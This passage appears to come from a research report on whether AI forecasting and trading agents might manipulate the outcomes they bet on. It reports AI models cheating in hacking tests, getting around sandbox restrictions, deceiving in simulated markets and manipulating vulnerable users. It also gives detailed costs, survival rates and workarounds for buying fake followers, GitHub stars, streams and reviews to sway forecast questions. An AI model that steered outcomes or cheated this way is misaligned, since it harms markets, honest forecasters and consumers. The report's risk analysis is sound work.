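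The study reports no steering. Even without the restrictions, it would have been a weak test of steering, because weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions.

Other people's trading agents may have fewer restrictions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge of AI bots that trade on news and market signals. Some look for signs of insider trading and alert people so they can make the same bets. A bot like this could alert people to the bets of someone who had bought followers for account X, even though the bot had no part in the scheme.

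In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading and credit card purchases (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An agent with both permissions could hold a bet and pay for something that affects the outcome.

### How a motive could arise

The simplest motive comes from the operator's instructions. An agent told to maximize profit has a reason to influence an outcome whenever doing so is profitable, unless its other instructions or its training rule that out. Zhang and colleagues' prompt described making money by betting on outcomes and by trading on price movements. A capable agent with more tools might also think of influencing the outcomes it had bet on.

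Training could also produce a motive that nobody intended. A developer who rewards a model for good Brier scores might get a model that tries to work out the right probability, or one that tries to get a good score by any available means. On resolved questions whose answers the models could not look up, both would behave the same way, so the developer could not tell from the scores which one training had produced. They might behave differently once they had tools and an unresolved question.

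Manipulation may be rare among models that have only ever answered with a number, because they have had no practice at influencing events and may never consider trying. The risk seems greater for general-purpose agents, because their developers also train them on tasks where they take actions and can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut.

Selection could also produce bots that influence the outcomes they forecast. A developer who runs many bots will keep the ones that score best. If one of them happened to post about the accounts it was forecasting, and the posts made its forecasts come true, the developer might keep that bot without knowing why it did well.

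Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender may drive away the readers whose tastes are hardest to predict, which makes its task easier.

Their simplest experiment resembled a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its future self. At each step, the agent could take a larger reward immediately or give up part of it to improve its position at the next step. The researchers set up the learning algorithm to optimize only the immediate reward, so the agent should always have taken it. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and replaced weak performers with variants of strong ones. Some agents learned to invest in the next step, because the outer loop selected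 copies by their results over many steps, which favored those that had improved their own future conditions. When the researchers moved agents between environments, so that an agent did not benefit from its own influence, the effect went away.

Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues later worked out how scoring rules reward a forecaster whose forecasts influence events. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. Manipulation earned reward during training in that experiment, but it cannot do so when a forecaster trains only on questions that had already resolved.

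Selection by average score would probably be slow to favor steering. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to reliably detect an average edge of 0.02 over the market. If steering a question improves a bot's score on it by 0.1225, as in the example of account X, the bot would have to steer about 57 of those 350 questions to gain that edge by steering alone. Selection by profit could favor steering much faster, because an agent can bet heavily on one market, and a single steered contract might make it the most profitable agent in the group.

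### Cheating and deception in other tests

There is no known case of an AI forecaster influencing how its own question resolves, and no known direct test of whether one would. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets and from tests of AI agents on other tasks.

Galanis ran 1,772 small simulated markets in which AI traders held private information and could post public messages. In 99% of the markets the traders on average held back information, and some of their messages were deceptive. Telling them to act strategically made no difference. They also planned badly, becoming more truthful in rounds 3 and 6 as if the market were about to close, even when it had nine rounds. Steering a follower count would take better planning, since the followers have to arrive before the snapshot. Most of the models in this experiment were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

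The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and either broke the rules or fell outside the task. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

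Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment where the test ran.

These results show that some current models will break rules to complete a task or get a better result, so it is harder to assume that a forecasting agent never would. They do not measure how often forecasting agents would engage in steering. The task in a hacking test is to break into something, so going too far is a natural mistake, whereas a forecasting question requires only a probability. According to The Decoder, AISI also attributes much of the variation between models to how developers train them and not just to ability,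 so more capable forecasters will not necessarily cheat more.

Much of this cheating also differs from outcome steering because it finds answers that already exist. Some models searched online for solutions or probed the evaluation software for answers, much as an agent could read the results file in PredictionMarketBench. Buying followers for account X instead changes an outcome that is still undecided. The attacks on systems outside the test are a closer parallel, since an agent that bought followers would also be acting on something outside its task.

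### Budgets, accounts and refusals

Most AI forecasters have no money to spend and no accounts on the sites whose numbers they forecast. Developers also train leading models to refuse requests for fake reviews or followers. The systems that ForecastBench and Metaculus rank today therefore probably do little to manipulate those numbers. The Prediction Arena agents could not have bought followers.

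Not having an account is less of a barrier for an agent that can operate a browser, because its operator can log it in to one. Access to spendable money is a stronger barrier, because an agent can't use a trading balance to buy followers unless it can also make payments. Robinhood's announcement suggests that companies are starting to let agents both trade and make payments.

A model that refuses a direct request for fake followers might still create them partway through a longer task. In AISI's hacking tests, models took prohibited shortcuts that nobody had asked for, and they often described these afterwards as allowed. An agent can also steer an outcome by buying ordinary advertising for account X, which a model has little reason to refuse.

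Operators can choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to remove its refusals. Some of these models forecast well. A bot using DeepSeek 3.2 came fifth among Metaculus's 65 in-house bots in spring 2026. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, lost the least of the six models that traded on Kalshi.

The operator could also buy the followers personally, using a bot that only reads the web to search thousands of markets for ones where a small change in a public number would decide a large payout. The bot would not need a budget or an account, and no one would have to ask it to fake anything.

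## The price and lifespan of fake followers, plays and stars

Whether a follower count can safely settle a question depends on how much fake followers cost and how long they last. The relevant cost is the price per surviving unit, which is what a buyer pays for each fake follower still on the page when the count is read. How long they last depends on the time until a purge, when the platform deletes the followers it judges fake. Manipulating the count fails if the followers cost more than the bet can earn, or if they disappear before the count is read.

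Suppose account X needs 6,000 more followers and each one costs c. If a share s of the order has arrived and is still there at noon, the buyer has to order 6,000/s followers and pays c/s for each one that counts. If s is 80%, the buyer has to order 7,500 followers and pays 1.25 times the list price for each one that counts.

Later revisions to a follower count usually don't change how a forecasting question resolves. If the question settles on 31 December, fake followers bought on 30 December that last a day work as well as permanent ones.

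### From a phone number to a follower

A fake follower starts as a fake account. Most platforms text a code to anyone who registers, so each new account needs a working phone number. SIM farms, which run thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, sell the use of a number for a single verification. Other businesses register accounts in bulk and sell them. Resale sites, often called panels, sell followers, likes or views in fixed quantities, and the sellers deliver them using accounts they control.

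The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes small vendors that broker other people's accounts and large ones that handle the whole process and offer customer support. It also introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the price of phone verifications on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the index, argues that the rest of the trade depends on these verifications.

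According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects prices and stock from several large vendors, and the index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

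Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram cost far more, at $1.02 and $0.89. Accounts on those two apps show a phone number, so users can see which country an account comes from. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Followers normally count equally whatever country their accounts come from, so a buyer can use whichever country is cheapest.

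These are list prices, and not every verification works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, each account verified through the first provider costs nearly five times the list price on average.

The index does not measure the price of a follower. One account can follow many others, so its owner can spread the cost of registration over many orders.

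### What researchers bought and how long it lasted

The best evidence on the price of fake engagement comes from researchers who bought some. De Cristofaro and colleagues bought likes for empty Facebook pages in 2014. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has run six purchase experiments since 2019.

For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten providers between September and November 2025. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The stated cost for these units, about 99,000 in total, was €252, or roughly €2.50 per thousand. The report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test on advertisements, so this price is uncertain.

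For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, the previous report in the series, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) paid €58 for about 24,000 units, or €2.40 per thousand. In the 2022 round, covered in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) paid €168 for about 27,000, or €6.15 per thousand.

These averages mix cheap and expensive kinds of engagement. COTSI cites the 2022 data as showing that €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. Comments made up 18% of the 2025 purchase but only 5% of the 2024 one, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

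Fredheim and colleagues estimate that the 1.4 billion fake followers TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2022 had a street value of at least €1.9 million, which works out at about €1.36 per thousand. At that price, the 6,000 followers that account X lacks would cost about €8. Followers on other platforms can cost several times as much, and Facebook and YouTube were the most expensive in 2024, but even at ten times the TikTok price, 6,000 followers would cost only about €80.

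Delivery slowed in 2025. Providers delivered 89% of purchased engagement within 24 hours in 2022 and 93% in 2024, but about 76.5% within 72 hours in 2025. TikTok and Instagram were the fastest that year, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, was the slowest. At the 2025 rate, someone who ordered 6,000 followers three days before the snapshot would receive about 4,600 in time.

Providers sometimes deliver more than the buyer ordered. In the 2025 test on advertisements, Instagram posts received an average of 340% of the comments ordered. Extra followers don't hurt a bet that an account will pass a million, but they could make a bet lose if it requires the count to finish inside a narrow range.

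The researchers counted how much engagement was still online four weeks after purchase.

| Platform | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 97% | 100% | 68% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The TikTok figure for 2025 is doubtful, because the report gives 68% in its table and 83% in its text. Even so, enforcement has clearly improved. On X, a buyer who needs engagement to last four weeks must now buy about 2.3 units for each one that remains, up from 1.2 in 2022.

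The reports do not give survival rates after one day or one week, which matter more to someone buying shortly before a snapshot. Removed engagement rarely comes back, so the four-week survival rate is a rough minimum for earlier dates. At least four-fifths of what providers delivered on Instagram in 2025 was therefore probably still there the next day.

A single order can also do much worse than the average. In 2022 Twitter removed every fake like from one of the researchers' tweets within 96 hours, although 82% of the fake engagement on the platform as a whole lasted four weeks. The orders were small, at about 790 units per post in 2025, and platforms might react differently to 100,000 new followers on one account.

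Fake followers may disappear faster than fake likes. VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified, but 70% of the engagement remained because likes and comments from deleted accounts still counted. Deleting a follower's account probably does lower the follower count. If so, account survival rates are a better guide to how long fake followers last. After five weeks, 4% of the fake accounts survived on VKontakte, 18% on X, 45% on YouTube and Bluesky, 61% on Facebook, 78% on Instagram and 96% on TikTok.

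A trader who has bet on No might try to get fake followers deleted by reporting them. In 2025 no platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers sent it directly, but similar activity on the researchers' other posts stayed up.

Proving who bought the followers would also be hard. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the researchers' ten payments and could reliably trace only four. One provider's account had received about $265,000 in 26 months, so one more purchase would not stand out.

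### Fake stars on GitHub

The purchase experiments follow a few hundred orders at most. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) instead searches the records of an entire platform. On GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, users can star a project, called a repository, to bookmark it or show that they like it. The researchers built a tool called StarScout and ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

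StarScout looks for two patterns. The low-activity pattern is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then never does anything again. The lockstep pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. The tool flags groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within a 30-day period. The method for finding these groups came from Facebook, which had used it to detect fake likes.

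The two patterns matched about 6 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them from lockstep groups. Some of the accounts that gave them may belong to real people, and many popular repositories receive a few fake stars without running a campaign. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than 10% of the total and where, in at least one month, fake stars numbered more than 50 and outnumbered real ones. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

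The researchers chose not to buy stars to test the tool, because the money would have gone to the sellers. They tested it on a known malware campaign instead, and it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. It is harder to know how many innocent projects the tool flags, so they looked for indirect evidence. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories and 57% of the flagged accounts no longer existed on GitHub, compared with 5% of repositories and 4% of accounts in a random sample.

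The 90% figure greatly overstates the risk to someone who buys stars to win a bet. Most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were probably malware. GitHub had good reason to delete them whether or not their stars were fake. A forecaster would more likely buy stars for a legitimate project.

The study does not report what share of fake stars disappeared from repositories that stayed online. In its examples, one repository kept 175 of 197 suspected fake stars after a year, while another lost almost all of its 149.

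In July 2024, sellers advertised stars for $0.10 to $2.00 each, and most promised delivery within hours or days. At $100 or more per thousand, stars cost far more than TikTok followers. But if a small project is only 50 stars short of 1,000, it could still be cheap to manipulate the outcome of a question about whether it will reach that number.

Buying stars seems to do little to attract real ones. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer from then on. These are correlations, and projects that buy stars may be weaker in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a buyer trying to reach a target count should expect to pay for almost all the missing stars.

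### Fake music streams and video views

The Centre national de la musique, a French public body, estimated that 1% to 3% of music streams in France in 2021 were fake, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New study highlights extent of fake music streaming*. Online agencies charged €150 for 10,000 to 20,000 streams, or €7.50 to €15 per thousand.

Some of the motives for faking streams that Centre national de la musique (2023) lists resemble outcome steering. They include holding a chart position, reaching a certain number of streams in the week of release, and harming a competitor by getting their music removed from the charts or the platform. Fake streams could therefore serve a bet against a song as well as a bet on it.

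Nobody knows the true rate of fraud, because the platforms report only what they detect. In a note on the study, the Centre national de la musique (2023) warns that Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The centre's president believes the true figure is well above 3%.

More recent figures from Deezer, a French streaming service, are higher. Fraud accounted for about 8% of all its streams in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*. Deezer (2026) reports that up to 85% of streams on AI-generated music were fraudulent. But AI-generated music received only 1% to 3% of all streams, so it can account for at most about 2.6 of those 8 percentage points, and most of the fake streams went to other music.

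Much of this fraud is meant to collect royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a US case involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, in which a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty in 2026. Such fraud is little help in estimating how quickly a platform would notice a sudden rise in plays of one song.

Royalties give the music industry a reason to look for fake plays. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that streaming services pay from a limited pool, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. In September 2026 music distributors agreed to new measures against fraud (Fielding, 2026, *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*). Follower counts don't determine shares of a royalty pool, so platforms may have less reason to police fake followers.

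Deezer stops paying for streams it judges fraudulent but does not necessarily subtract them from the public count. Kalshi can exclude them only if adjusted figures appear before the contract expires.

Video views are the cheapest metric to fake. In 2025, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, or about 6 cents per thousand. The NATO reports do not compare the lifespan of views with that of other engagement. On YouTube, 56% of all purchased engagement remained after four weeks.

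Ordinary advertising can also buy views cheaply. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on ad campaigns across five platforms and got 206,234 views, about €0.63 per thousand. They ran the ads from fake accounts, but the platforms' own advertising systems delivered the views, so a purge of bot activity would be less likely to remove them. The same €130 brought only 200 likes. Someone could therefore use ads to raise a view count for about ten times the price of fake views on X, but raising followers or likes this way would probably cost far more.

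### Why running totals and period counts differ for a buyer

Follower and star counts are running totals, or stock metrics, while a song's first-week streams are a flow metric, an amount per period. The difference determines when and how often a buyer has to pay, and what a purge can undo.

Someone manipulating a stock metric, such as a follower count, can buy at any time before the snapshot, but some of what they buy will disappear before then. If account X were on the platform X and its followers disappeared at the 2025 rate for all engagement there, a buyer who ordered four weeks early would need about 13,800 followers to have 6,000 left. Buying early doesn't help with a flow metric, such as first-week streams, because streams from the week before release don't count.

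Bought followers also keep counting until the platform deletes them. If fakes help account X pass a million followers on 31 December, they can help it stay above a million for a question that settles in January. Streams have to be bought again for each period because the count restarts from zero. Adding 10,000 streams a day for a week would cost between €525 and €1,050 at the French prices.

A purge can remove fakes added to a stock metric, such as a follower count, at any point in an account's history, including those unrelated to the bet. Account X could gain 6,000 bought followers on 30 December and lose 20,000 old ones the next morning. This adds risk for both the buyer and honest forecasters. Deleting accounts changes an already published flow metric, such as plays per week, only if the platform recalculates it.

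Some flow metrics also take more accounts to inflate than others. A thousand extra monthly listeners may cost more than a thousand extra streams, because a listener count should include each account only once, whereas one account can add many plays to a stream total.

The table below gives prices and survival rates by metric. For mixed engagement, the price is the total cost divided by the number of units delivered.

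| Metric | Price per thousand | Delivery time | Left after one day | Left after one week | Left after one month | Source and year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok followers | at least €1.36 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Fredheim and colleagues, 2022 |
| Views on a typical post | €0.11 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | COTSI, 2022 |
| Likes on a typical post | €1 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | COTSI, 2022 |
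| Comments on a typical post | €50 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | COTSI, 2022 |
| Views on X | €0.06 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2025 |
| Mixed engagement, six platforms | €6.15 | 89% in 24 hours | unknown | unknown | 93% | Fredheim and colleagues, 2022 |
| Mixed engagement, six platforms | €2.40 | 93% in 24 hours | unknown | unknown | 86% | Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024 |
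| Mixed engagement, seven platforms | about €2.50 (uncertain) | 76.5% in 72 hours | unknown | unknown | 43% (X) to 100% (Bluesky) | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2025 |
| GitHub stars | $100 to $2,000 | instant to 30 days (sellers' claims) | unknown | unknown | unknown | He and colleagues, 2024 |
| Music streams | €7.50 to €15 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | The Brussels Times, French study published in 2023 |

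## Fake reviews and ratings

A fake follower always raises a follower count by one, but a fake review's effect on an average rating depends on how many reviews the product already has. Suppose a question asks whether product Y, which has 200 reviews averaging 4.2 stars, will show an average of at least 4.4 at noon on 31 December.

### How added reviews move an average

If a product has n reviews averaging a stars, then k more reviews of s stars each change the average to

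(na + ks)/(n + k).

Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − a)/(s − t).

For product Y and five-star reviews, k is 200 × 0.2/0.6 = 66.7, so a buyer needs 67 reviews. If the product had 20,000 reviews, the same change would take 6,667. Targets close to five stars require many more reviews, so lifting product Y to 4.9 would take 1,400.

Lowering a high average takes far fewer fake reviews than raising it. A one-star review is 3.2 stars below product Y's average, while a five-star review is only 0.8 above it, so the first one-star review moves the average four times as far as a five-star review would. The last column of the table below matters to anyone who has bet that a rating will fall.

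| Existing reviews, averaging 4.2 | Five-star reviews needed to reach 4.4 | One-star reviews needed to reach 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 667 | 134 |
| 20,000 | 6,667 | 1,334 |

Rounding can reduce these numbers. If the page rounds to the nearest tenth, an average of 4.35 appears as 4.4, and product Y needs 47 five-star reviews instead of 67. A displayed 4.2 may be an average anywhere from 4.15 to just under 4.25, so product Y actually needs between 33 and 62. On a site that rounds to half stars, 14 five-star reviews would raise the display from 4.0 to 4.5, because 4.25 rounds up.

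Some sites may also give reviews unequal weight. If each new review counts w times as much as an old one, the buyer needs k/w of them. Product Y needs 134 five-star reviews if new reviews count half as much as old ones, and 34 if they count double. Reviews have zero weight if a filter keeps them out of the average, or if they are unverified and the site counts only confirmed purchases. When a site keeps its weights secret, neither a buyer nor an honest forecaster can calculate the number in advance.

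A question about the number of reviews is simpler. Taking product Y from 200 reviews to 250 requires 50 more, whatever their ratings.

### What Amazon sellers paid and what they got

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to review their products. In 2020 they counted about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. Research assistants picked posts from these groups roughly at random, traced them to the products on Amazon, and recorded when each seller began and stopped recruiting. They found about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020.

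The reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a full refund from the seller. About 15% of products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labeled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product.

In the first two weeks of a review-buying campaign, the average rating of new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars relative to 2,714 competing products for which the researchers saw no review buying. After that, the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of reviews per week nearly doubled and stayed high for more than a month, so these campaigns changed review counts more reliably than ratings.

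A product's overall average rating moves less than the average of its new reviews. The median product had 45 reviews when its seller started recruiting. Six extra five-star reviews would raise the average of a product with 45 reviews from 4.4 to 4.47, but that of a product with 450 only to 4.41.

Ratings eventually fell below their starting level because one-star reviews became more common once the recruiting stopped. For products that had been on Amazon less than 60 days, more than 20% of reviews were one-star two months after the campaign ended. He et al. conclude that the fake reviews had mostly led people to buy poor products, which they then complained about. Someone who bought reviews in October to win a bet that settles on 31 December might therefore end up with a lower rating than if they had done nothing.

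Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. That figure includes both honest and bought reviews, so it is not the share of fakes that Amazon caught. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, so about half of the deleted reviews would still have appeared in a snapshot taken seven weeks after posting. The researchers could not see reviews that Amazon blocked before publication, which may be numerous. Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, according to Capital One figures cited by Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

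A sudden purge can still ruin a campaign. In March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. The 74 products whose sellers started recruiting around that time had no statistically significant increase in total reviews. Those sellers presumably did not expect the purge, and a bettor would face the same risk.

### What a review costs someone who is not the seller

The seller gets back part of what a fake review costs, because the refunded purchase is also a sale. He and colleagues put the seller's cost at

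P(1 − λ + τ + F + c) + commission,

where P is the price, λ the seller's gross margin, τ the sales tax rate (6.56% on average), F the PayPal fee (2.9%) and c Amazon's share of the sale (usually 8% or 15%). In their example, a $25 product costs $15 to make, so λ is 40%. With c at 8% and no commission, each review costs the seller about $19. About 2.4 extra sales to ordinary customers would cover that, so a seller who had also bet on the product's rating might be able to raise it at no net cost.

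A bettor with no stake in the product has to refund the whole price with tax and fees, P(1 + τ + F), or about $27 per review for the same product. One review therefore costs more than all 6,000 TikTok followers in the previous section. If product Y costs $25, the 67 reviews cost about $1,830. For a product with 20,000 reviews, the cost is about $182,000.

He and colleagues argue that sellers on Amazon are unlikely to buy fake negative reviews of their competitors, because the attacker would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product and the benefit would be spread across all the other products customers might buy instead. The second reason doesn't apply to a bettor, who collects the whole payout if the rating falls. If reviewers accepted the same terms for one-star reviews, the 14 needed to lower product Y's rating to 4.0 would cost about $380. For highly rated products, a bet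 that the rating will fall is therefore much easier to rig than a bet that it will rise.

### Sites that require a purchase and sites that do not

The Amazon researchers could watch people recruit fake reviewers, but most others have had to infer fakery from where suspicious reviews turn up. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated reviews flagged by Yelp's filtering software as a stand-in for fake ones. Flagged reviews were more common for businesses with low ratings, for independent restaurants, and for restaurants with more close competitors. This method misses fakes that the software let through and counts honest reviews that it flagged by mistake.

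*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares the reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011, rather than judging individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months.

The average hotel had 120 reviews and 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor, compared with 42 reviews and 3.95 stars on Expedia. The two sites may attract different travelers, so this difference alone doesn't prove cheating. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbors did. They expected independent hotels with small owners to cheat most, because a fake review helps only one hotel, while a scandal could hurt every hotel a larger company owns.

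Relative to Expedia, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel owned by a large company. A hotel within half a kilometer of such an independent hotel had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel. If a hotel had 120 reviews averaging 3.52 stars, seven more five-star reviews would raise its average to 3.60, and six more one-star reviews would lower it to 3.40.

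The evidence for fake negative reviews is stronger. When the researchers controlled for features such as a hotel's age and class, the effects on five-star reviews shrank by about half, which suggests that unmeasured differences between hotels might explain part of the remaining effects. The effect of having a neighbor did not shrink. TripAdvisor's users also have no obvious reason to especially dislike hotels next to small independents. However, the researchers estimated differences between types of hotel, not how many reviews were fake overall.

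If fakes had been equally common on both sites, they would have canceled out of the comparison. The pattern suggests that requiring reviewers to book a room discouraged fakes. A booking costs money and requires a credit card, which makes the reviewer easier to identify. Mayzlin and colleagues regard the risk of exposure as the main deterrent to posting fake reviews.

Sellers on Amazon got around a purchase requirement by refunding the reviewers. Nearly all the reviews on these sellers' products came from verified purchases, including 98% of the ones Amazon later deleted, so the label is weak evidence that a review is honest. The requirement does set a minimum price for each review, which is high for a hotel room and low for a $10 phone case. A resolution source that counts only verified reviews therefore offers much more protection when the product is expensive.

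The risk of exposure may also deter a bettor less than it deters a hotel owner. After an executive solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a public warning on one Irish hotel and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. A bettor who doesn't own the hotel loses nothing from such a penalty, and one who had bet against its rating might gain.

### Reviews written by language models

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, used it to check 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products. Pangram reported in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* that the AI-generated share ranged from 1.7% for gardening products to 5.2% for baby products. Of the reviews it classed as AI-written, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, while 21% of those it classed as human gave one star.

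These figures are weak evidence of fraud, because a real customer may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest review and a person can write a fake one by hand. Even a small rate of false alarms would also account for much of a share as low as 3%.

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for the effects of AI in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024. About 60% of the reviews were verified, meaning Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews in the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. They did not try to identify which individual reviews were written with AI.

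Unverified reviews became slightly harsher relative to verified ones. Their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Model releases, not price cuts, drove the change. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack their competitors.

This evidence is indirect and mixed. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another but found no significant change in how similar the reviews were. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, and the data exclude these. If Trustpilot catches self-promotion more often than attacks, the remaining reviews would look more negative than the full set people submitted. The study can't estimate the total share of reviews that AI wrote.

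The Amazon reviews that Pangram flagged were mostly positive, whereas the change on Trustpilot was negative. The cost of posting may explain part of the difference, because an attacker must buy a competitor's product to leave a verified one-star review on Amazon but can post an unverified review on Trustpilot without buying anything. Language models make the text almost free on both sites, but the product was always the main expense on Amazon. Cheaper writing therefore probably helps manipulators most on sites where anyone can post.

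Readers can't reliably spot these reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 UK adults judged whether 50 reviews of home and kitchen products were genuine. Half were real Amazon reviews and half came from OpenAI's o1 model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and recognized only 36% of the fakes. They were more suspicious of enthusiastic reviews, so fake negative ones fooled them more often.

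Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. They tended to classify almost every review as real, and o1 detected only about 1% of the reviews it had generated. The models were current in early 2025, and the researchers did not train them for detection. Meng and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a specially trained detector did well, and others in which detectors failed when the model that had written the text was unknown.

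Platforms can use more than a review's text to detect fakes. Trustpilot says its automated systems find about 82% of the fake reviews it removes, partly by looking for unusual activity and signs of coordination. So 67 well-written reviews meant to influence a forecasting question might fool every reader and still attract the platform's attention because they arrived in the same week.

### The US rule on fake reviews and followers

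The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took full effect on 21 October 2024. It covers fake reviews and fake indicators of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers, views and plays.

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). If a court treated each of the 67 reviews for product Y as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.6 million. The template is for a letter dated 22 December 2025, which warns a company that FTC staff have reason to believe it is breaking the agency's rule on fake reviews. The letter is not a formal finding, and it asks for a reply within five business days. In February 2019, before the rule existed, the FTC brought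 a case against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought fake reviews on Amazon.

The rule's main provisions on reviews appear not to cover a private bettor who pays for reviews of somebody else's product to win a forecast. They apply to a "business," which the rule defines as an individual or organization that sells products or services. The ban on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the business itself or of what it sells.

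A company that bets may face tighter limits. The rule forbids a business to create fake reviews or pay for reviews that express a particular opinion, even if the reviews are of another company's products. On that wording, a firm that sells forecasts would break the rule if it had its software write fake reviews of product Y, as would a seller who bought fake reviews of its own product to win a bet. The FTC says that an individual in the business of selling or creating fake reviews could also be liable.

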